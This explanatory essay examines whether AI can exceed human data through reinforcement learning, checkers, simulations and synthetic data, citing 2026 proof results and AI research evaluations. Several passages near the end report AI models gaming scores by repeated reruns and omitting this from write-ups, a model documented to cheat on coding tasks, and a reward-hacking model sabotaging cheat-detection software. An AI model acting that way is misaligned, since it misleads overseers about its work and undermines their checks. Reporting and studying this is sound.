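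Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, which included logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and programming. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model failed however many attempts it had. When the models were allowed many attempts (large k), the gains were greatest where the original model had been weakest. In mathematics, where the original model was already fairly good, the gains were often small or absent, which agrees with Yue and colleagues.

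In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the matter with skills that no model could have read about. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model what each one did. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to do this, and could also handle longer chains than it had practised. Training it to imitate its own correct answers didn't have the same effect. This is a modest kind of new ability, but much of mathematics consists of combining known steps in new ways.

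The distinction between ability and reliability also fails for long arguments. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99.9% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The model can then prove something it practically couldn't before, without having learned any new steps. With unlimited attempts, even a bad language model would eventually write out every proof, because it gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

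Yue and colleagues are probably right about short training of small models. Their finding is much weaker evidence about the largest models, which developers have trained with far more computation and on a wider range of problems. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those models because the developers don't release the versions from before reinforcement learning. But it seems very unlikely that a model trained only to predict text would have produced the proofs of 2026 in any affordable number of attempts.

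### The results of 2026

One of these results came on FrontierMath, a fixed set of problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved.

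The other results are proofs of statements that nobody had known to be true. In September, according to Scientific American, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that a fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. Like the Yang–Mills problem, this was one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems.

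On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...

and which mathematicians can extend to almost all complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers, every s for which ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of exactly 1/2. It follows that the number of primes below x never strays from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of x.

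The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code people have written. Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, and Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, noted on the day that experts would still have to do so. The next day, two organisations responsible for Lean and Mathlib endorsed it as a proof of the classical conjecture, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

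Nobody yet understands the proof in the ordinary sense. An attempt to write it out for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that the proof has been "found and formally verified", but expects that it will be arduous for people to understand.

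Four days after the Riemann announcement, OpenAI released a proof about how fast large tables of numbers, called matrices, can be multiplied. The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations. Researchers had spent decades reducing the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected it to eventually reach 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how the model proved that the true value is 2.25, by finding a method with that exponent and showing that no method can have a lower one.

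In six papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the model constructed "exotic" spheres. Such a space can be deformed continuously into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere and back, but the deformation always creates a crease or a corner in at least one direction.

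Some of these results, including the exponent of 9/4, contradicted what most experts believed. Another came in October, when OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Computer scientists had based a large body of work on this hypothesis, the assumption that certain logic puzzles always take exponentially longer to solve as they get bigger. A model that answered by a vote among its human sources, as in the chess experiments, would have gotten both questions wrong. A checker let these models reach correct answers that contradicted what they had learned from people.

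Models are therefore better than the best humans at finding proofs, at least on some problems that specialists had worked on for decades. It is harder to say how far ahead they are. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of the famous problems its models tried and failed to solve, so the successes may make the models look better than they are. FrontierMath avoids this bias because Epoch AI chose the problems beforehand.

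The Riemann proof was also a joint effort. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Like the Swedish mammography trial, the proof shows what an expert can do with AI, but not how far the model would have got alone.

### What the developers have said about training

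DeepMind and DeepSeek published their methods in enough detail for others to copy much of them, but the companies behind the 2026 proofs have disclosed far less. 4 gravitons notes that OpenAI gave little more than a rough timeline of how it obtained the Yang–Mills result. Anyone can check the proofs using the Lean files, but the files don't show what text or problems the models were trained on.

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first model of this kind, in 2024, it said that the model had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and that it improved with more of this training and with more computing time to answer. The models of 2026 probably come from a much larger version of the same process. Nobody outside the companies knows how many problems these models were trained on, who or what wrote the problems, or whether the developers had already used every mathematics paper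 they could get. The first premise of Zoellner's argument, that the data had run out, is therefore a guess for these models.

### How mathematics differs from Go

AlphaGo Zero needed no human games because even a random player finishes a game of Go, and one side wins, so it could learn from its first game. But a random series of tactics in Lean almost never proves anything interesting, so a program that started from scratch would go a very long time without a reward. Imitating human proofs lets the program start earning rewards sooner, as imitating human replays did for AlphaStar.

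Self-play also adjusts the difficulty automatically, since a program's opponent is always about as strong as the program. A theorem's difficulty doesn't adjust to the model, so someone has to supply problems that the model can solve some of the time. AlphaProof's came from a million human problems and from variants of the problem it was working on.

Finally, unlike the rules of Go, which define winning, the rules of logic don't determine which theorems are worth proving. The proof checker Lean will accept proofs of any number of theorems that nobody cares about. Riemann chose the question about the zeta function that became the Riemann hypothesis, and later mathematicians developed most of the concepts that a proof might use.

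In parts of mathematics, programs have learned to solve problems without human proofs. AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind built before its program for the 2024 Olympiad, learned from 100 million computer-generated examples. A computer drew random diagrams, worked out everything that followed from them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the program solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems. The best earlier program had solved ten, and an average gold medallist would solve about 26. But people had designed AlphaGeometry's geometrical language and rules of deduction, and it could only solve geometry problems.

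*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a program that was given only the axioms of a subject. Minimo generated conjectures, tried to prove them, and learned to generate ones that were hard but that it could still prove. It got better at both generating and proving conjectures in logic, arithmetic and group theory, but the theorems it proved were elementary.

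The models that solved the famous problems instead began with an enormous amount of human mathematics, and they used it. Douglas and colleagues complained, among other things, that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction in the Yang–Mills proof rests.

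## Whether the result carries over to tasks without a checker

The general conclusion depends on premise 3, that the domains where data will run out next resemble those where models have already passed the best humans. Go, chess and formal mathematics all have a checker, so programs could learn from their own scored attempts instead of human records. Most work has no comparable checker. A manager or a teacher may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, or never find out.

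### What games supply

Games provide exact rules, an unambiguous score, practically unlimited trials that take few resources to run, and an opponent that improves as the program does. Most real tasks lack at least one of these.

A computer can simulate a game of Go exactly, but it can't do the same for a fusion reactor, one of Hobson's examples. Physicists know the basic equations for the hot gas inside a reactor, but solving them in full would take far too much computation, so engineers rely on approximations. A design that works in the approximation may fail when somebody builds it.

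Testing a drug in patients takes far longer than playing a game of Go. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss the objection that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years, because of regulation and the risk to patients. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. If a clinical trial took five years and the world could run 1,000 at once, 4.9 million trials would take 24,500 years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. Simulated trials would be faster, but a simulation only approximates how a real patient would respond.

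Research proposals have no unambiguous score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate proposals that a language model had written. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings, and the final test kept only 92 pairs of proposals, all with high agreement. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A model trained on such answers would often learn from verdicts that other experts reject. The test also could not show that a model had surpassed the experts, because it counts every disagreement with them as a mistake.

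Software engineering has a fairly good checker, since programmers can write automatic tests, but it has no opponent to keep the difficulty about right. People have to keep finding harder problems, and Forethought describes start-ups that build them from existing software systems. This works only as long as some of the systems people have built are ones the model can't build.

### Designs that exploit a simulation

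Zoellner suggested that computers could simulate physics, software and reactors, which would make it practical to run many trials, as in games. Hobson replied that people and neural networks use simulations differently. An engineer uses a simulation under the conditions where it is accurate and adjusts it when it isn't. A network that learns from its score will move towards any design that scores well, including one that works only because of an error in the simulation. To be useful for training, the simulation would have to cover everything a human engineer might consider, be accurate enough for success to carry over to reality, and run fast enough for millions of blind attempts.

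This has happened many times. In the 1990s Robert Feldt used a program that imitates evolution to design software to brake aircraft as they land. Some designs applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the simulation recorded it as zero. Those designs got excellent scores for landings that would have destroyed the aircraft.

How much damage such errors do depends on how they are distributed. Suppose that a design's simulated score, s, is its true quality, q, plus an error, e. If q and e are independent, both follow a bell curve around zero, and their variances are σ_q² and σ_e², then the expected true quality of a design with score s is

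E[q | s] = s × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

If the two variances are equal, half of the winning design's apparent advantage is error and half is real, so a wider search will still find better designs. In that case, Hobson's objection is a reason to reduce the estimated advantage, but not to reject the method.

However, bell curves make enormous errors extremely rare, and errors from software bugs don't follow a bell curve. If one design in a million triggers a bug like the one in Feldt's simulation, a search through a thousand designs will probably miss it, but a search through a billion will almost certainly find it and rank it first, so the extra computation makes the result worse.

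Programs trained in simulation have nevertheless worked in the real world. In February 2022, six months before Hobson's post, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a network trained in simulation had controlled the shape of the gas in a real fusion reactor in Lausanne. The researchers varied uncertain physical quantities during training so that the network couldn't rely on one exact setting. They also penalised it for entering conditions they knew the simulation handled badly. They did for the network what Hobson said human engineers do for themselves. They were also controlling an existing reactor, which is much easier to check than a design for a new one.

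Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported in 2023 that their racing drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on a real track, which makes it weakly superhuman at racing there. Swift learned to fly in simulation. The researchers then recorded about a minute of real flight, measured how it differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulation, and trained Swift further.

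Both projects could compare the simulation with reality within seconds or minutes. Without that comparison, a program's faults can go unnoticed for a long time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Hobson's case of fundamental physics would be even harder to check. Even if a computer could simulate a new theory proposed by an AI, physicists might not recognise which of the simulated objects was a proton.

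### Learning from the world instead

Silver and Sutton would avoid the simulation by letting programs learn from the world. They argue that human data contains only what people already know, whereas a program's own experience keeps growing and becomes more informative as the program improves. Based on this view, Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first round of venture funding in European history. Three of the new cofounders worked on AlphaStar, which needed human replays to get started.

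Sutton has gone further and now opposes most substitutes for real experience. He founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that both call synthetic data (training data generated by computers) "a big mistake". Their reason is what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any program or simulator. They argue that every approximation of the world will therefore be wrong somewhere, so a program has to keep correcting its own approximation while it works. Today's language models mostly stop learning when training ends.

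*图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) describes a July 2026 talk in which Sutton criticised companies for building models of the world as low-level physics simulators. He said a useful model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" He admitted that he could not yet build the system he had in mind, and that human-level AI might take another five, ten or even 20 years.

Sutton's examples of success come from much smaller worlds. According to *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026), Sutton holds that training on fixed human data has reached its limit, and he points to AlphaGo and AlphaProof as evidence that learning from experience works. But AlphaGo's games took place inside a computer, and a language model wrote the statements that AlphaProof practised on. Sutton could fairly answer that the rules of Go and logic don't approximate anything, so this practice was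 real experience. The two programs then show that learning from experience works where the rules are exact, which few people dispute, but they are weak evidence about a world too big to simulate.

Trials also take longer in the world than in a game. A program that learns to advise people about careers would have to wait years to see how its advice turned out, and by then the job market would have changed.

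Real experience also doesn't prevent a program from exploiting its score. Silver and Sutton mention heart rate as a possible reward, and a person who wants to get fitter might ask a program to lower their resting heart rate. Some drugs lower it without making anyone fitter. Silver and Sutton suggest letting user feedback adjust which measurements a program tries to improve. This should work for problems that users notice, but it would do little about advice that feels helpful but does harm ten years later.

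### Training on a model's own output

A developer with neither a simulation nor a measurement could have a model write more text and train the next model on it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the entire set, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated this. The text got worse with each generation, an effect they called model collapse. A passage that began with medieval church architecture ended, by the ninth generation, in a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

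When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions an unusual fact, and each model learns from 1,000 of the previous model's sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model can't reproduce a fact missing from its training data, so the loss is permanent. Common facts hardly ever vanish this way, so the output becomes steadily more ordinary. Each model also adds errors, which the next one learns as if they were true.

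Keeping the original data prevents most of the damage. Shumailov and colleagues found much less degradation when they retained a tenth of the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, pointed out that developers have no reason to throw away their human data, and compared replacing the old data in every generation with adding to it. For linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, they worked out the error exactly. If the first model's error is E₁, then after n generations

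error when replacing the data = n × E₁

error when adding to the data ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²) × E₁

The sum in the second line never exceeds about 1.64. After 100 generations, replacing the data multiplies the error by 100, while adding to it raises the error by less than two thirds. Adding data limits the error because the newest data makes up only 1/n of the total in the nth generation, so new mistakes have less and less influence. Experiments with small language models followed the same pattern.

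In the second formula, though, the error doesn't fall below E₁, so keeping the human data stops the models from getting much worse but doesn't make them better than the first one. To improve, models need some way of telling good output from bad. AlphaGo Zero used the results of games for this, and AlphaProof used Lean.

Forethought thinks developers will be able to go beyond human data anyway, though with more difficulty. It describes a rough ceiling on the quality of human data, set by the best demonstrations experts could record and the hardest practice problems developers could derive from things people have built. Beyond that ceiling, developers would have no human examples to copy. So far, they have improved their data by moving it towards the ceiling. For example, they discarded bad web pages, and OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples.

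Forethought suggests two ways for models to keep improving. A model can think for a long time about a problem and then learn to produce the result quickly, which is how AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its search. A model can also create problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Both take more work than recording an expert, so progress would slow down once models pass the human level, though Forethought expects the slowdown to be modest. Each improvement might take 50% longer, but if each would otherwise have come faster than the last, progress would still accelerate.

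Longer thinking produces better training data only if it leads to better answers. In Go, the results of finished games kept AlphaGo Zero's evaluations tied to winning. But a model that spends a week on a research proposal may just find more reasons for its first opinion, and if that opinion is wrong, training on the result would reinforce the mistake. The argument is therefore more convincing for mathematics and software, where a model can check its work, than for the tasks that premise 3 depends on.

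Forethought also suggests that even capable models may have too little text to learn from when an idea is new. Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind most of them, from millions of human-written blog posts, tutorials and programs. If a model invents something equally important, no such material will exist, and a few papers by the model won't be enough because models need so many examples to learn a concept. The model could write the tutorials itself, but training on purely synthetic text often works less well than training on a mixture that includes human text.

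For ordinary jobs, Forethought suggests collecting more records of people working. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, a model would have more than 300 years of experience in each one to learn from. Companies may refuse to share such data because it often gives them an advantage over competitors. The recordings would also show human-level work, so on their own they would help a model match people more than surpass them.

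### AI research as a test

Hobson expected AI to make no breakthroughs in AI research, and thought it would be hard to tell whether a program had made one, because it could do well on any particular test through a collection of special tricks. AI research is only partly checkable. A training run produces a score, but each run costs money, the scores vary by chance, and a good score doesn't show that an idea is new or useful.

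*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about it.

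On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15%. The improvement also seemed to come from methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs when their ideas didn't work, which gave chance more opportunities to produce a good result. If a method is useless and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. In the formula for simulated designs, σ_q is then zero and the winner's whole advantage is error. The models' written reasoning shows that both recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model).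 Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

This is a clear case of what Hobson feared, except that the models exploited random variation instead of a simulator's bugs. Epoch AI's staff found it by reading the models' work, and they conclude that a person would have to check all research such models produce. If developers automatically rewarded a model for its best score, training would encourage this behaviour.

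Cheating has also made it harder to measure what models can do. OpenAI states in its own documentation that its GPT-5.6 Sol model sometimes cheats (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to estimate how long a software task Sol can complete, measured in hours of human work, and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. According to R&D World, one way of counting gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of its figures for Sol as robust. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), also from METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure.

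Models did much better in another test from October 2026. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments and learn from the results, using eight new, open-ended AI research tasks. The model proposed an experiment, a separate coding program carried it out, and the model used the report to decide what to try next. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used their best attempt on each as the standard.

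Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach some score, Opus 5.5 would need about 17. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but lies above one. An average attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores did not accelerate in the same way and still doubled about every 14.6 months.

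The two results are compatible, because the tests asked for different things:

| | Epoch AI's test | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| The model's job | Invent a method, program it, test it and write it up | Choose experiments and interpret them |
| Who wrote the code | The model | A separate coding program |
| Computing budget | 3,000 hours | 40 hours |
| Human standard | One published invention | The best expert attempt on each of eight tasks |
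| Best result | 15% of the human gain | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency |

Epoch AI's human standard is also harsher than it looks, because researchers try many ideas and the ones that work are more likely to become papers. A typical researcher with 3,000 hours of computing might not have matched this invention either. A single invention is also a small sample, so the models might do better with another.

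But having the right idea was not enough. Newer models had probably read the paper during training, and GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, though it still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several discouraging experiments. The coding program in TasteVal took over much of this work, which may explain part of the difference.

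TasteVal gave models a problem and a score, so it didn't test whether they could decide what was worth studying. Sherburn counts the choice of problem as part of research taste but measured only the rest. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested both parts in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Fable 5's 60% on *TASTE* fits the same pattern, though Opus 5.5 and other newer models might score higher.

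Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between what models can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results, and so overstate how close that automation is. In their first experiment, agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) wrote complete research papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected". They plan to repeat the experiment as models improve.

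There is good evidence of a gap between tasks with a checker and tasks without one, but it is harder to show that the gap is growing. The rejected papers and the tests of research judgement mostly show how models performed at a single point in time. TasteVal, the one test with a long record, shows rapid improvement on research that is at least somewhat open-ended. But models could be improving at both kinds of task while the gap grows.

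### Whether practice on checkable tasks helps elsewhere

A task may not need its own checker if practice on mathematics and programming also makes a model better at writing, planning and judging. The early evidence was discouraging. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning on problems with definite answers, mixed languages in its solutions and had limited ability to write and answer open questions. DeepSeek trained the final R1 model on other kinds of examples and on human preferences to make it more useful.

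In a more systematic study in 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models that did well in mathematics and found that most had improved little at other things. They then trained one model on mathematics in two ways. Imitating worked solutions made it worse at many unrelated tasks, but reinforcement learning on the same problems mostly preserved or improved its other abilities. This suggests that the method of training matters as much as the subject. The tests of other abilities had answers that the researchers could check, so the results don't show whether the model's judgement improved. Forethought still considered such transfer fairly limited in September 2026.

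Bad behavior can transfer too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model had learned to cheat on programming exercises by making the tests pass without solving the problems. The model also began to misbehave in other situations. In one test, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage software for detecting such cheating. Anthropic had taught the model about the cheats and chosen exercises on which they worked, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

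Developers can also try to build a checker for tasks that lack one by writing down what a good answer should contain. Another model then decides whether each answer meets each criterion. If criterion i is worth wᵢ points, and cᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + ... + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + wₖ)

For a question about a child's fever, the criteria might be to name the warning signs (5 points), ask the child's age (3 points) and avoid technical language (2 points). An answer that meets the first and third would earn a reward of 0.7. In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, trained a model on such rewards. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, it scored up to about 30% higher than a model trained on a single overall mark for each answer. But HealthBench also grades answers by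 written criteria, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that kind of grading.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 partly by having the model grade its own answers to open-ended questions against written criteria. Moonshot also kept training the grader on problems with checkable answers, hoping this would make its judgements of open-ended answers more reliable too.

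A model trained on written criteria could surpass the people who wrote them, because recognising good work is often easier than producing it. A food critic, for example, can recognise a better meal than they could cook. But the criteria can't reward a quality that nobody thought to include, and a model may learn to meet all of them with a bad answer. Hobson's objection therefore applies to written criteria as much as to a simulated reactor.

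Epoch AI has used written criteria to test models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong then tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general capabilities index, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Yet Claude had helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026, which the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts as formally verified. If skill at checkable tasks carried over fully, a model from that generation should have had little trouble planning projects for a small research group.
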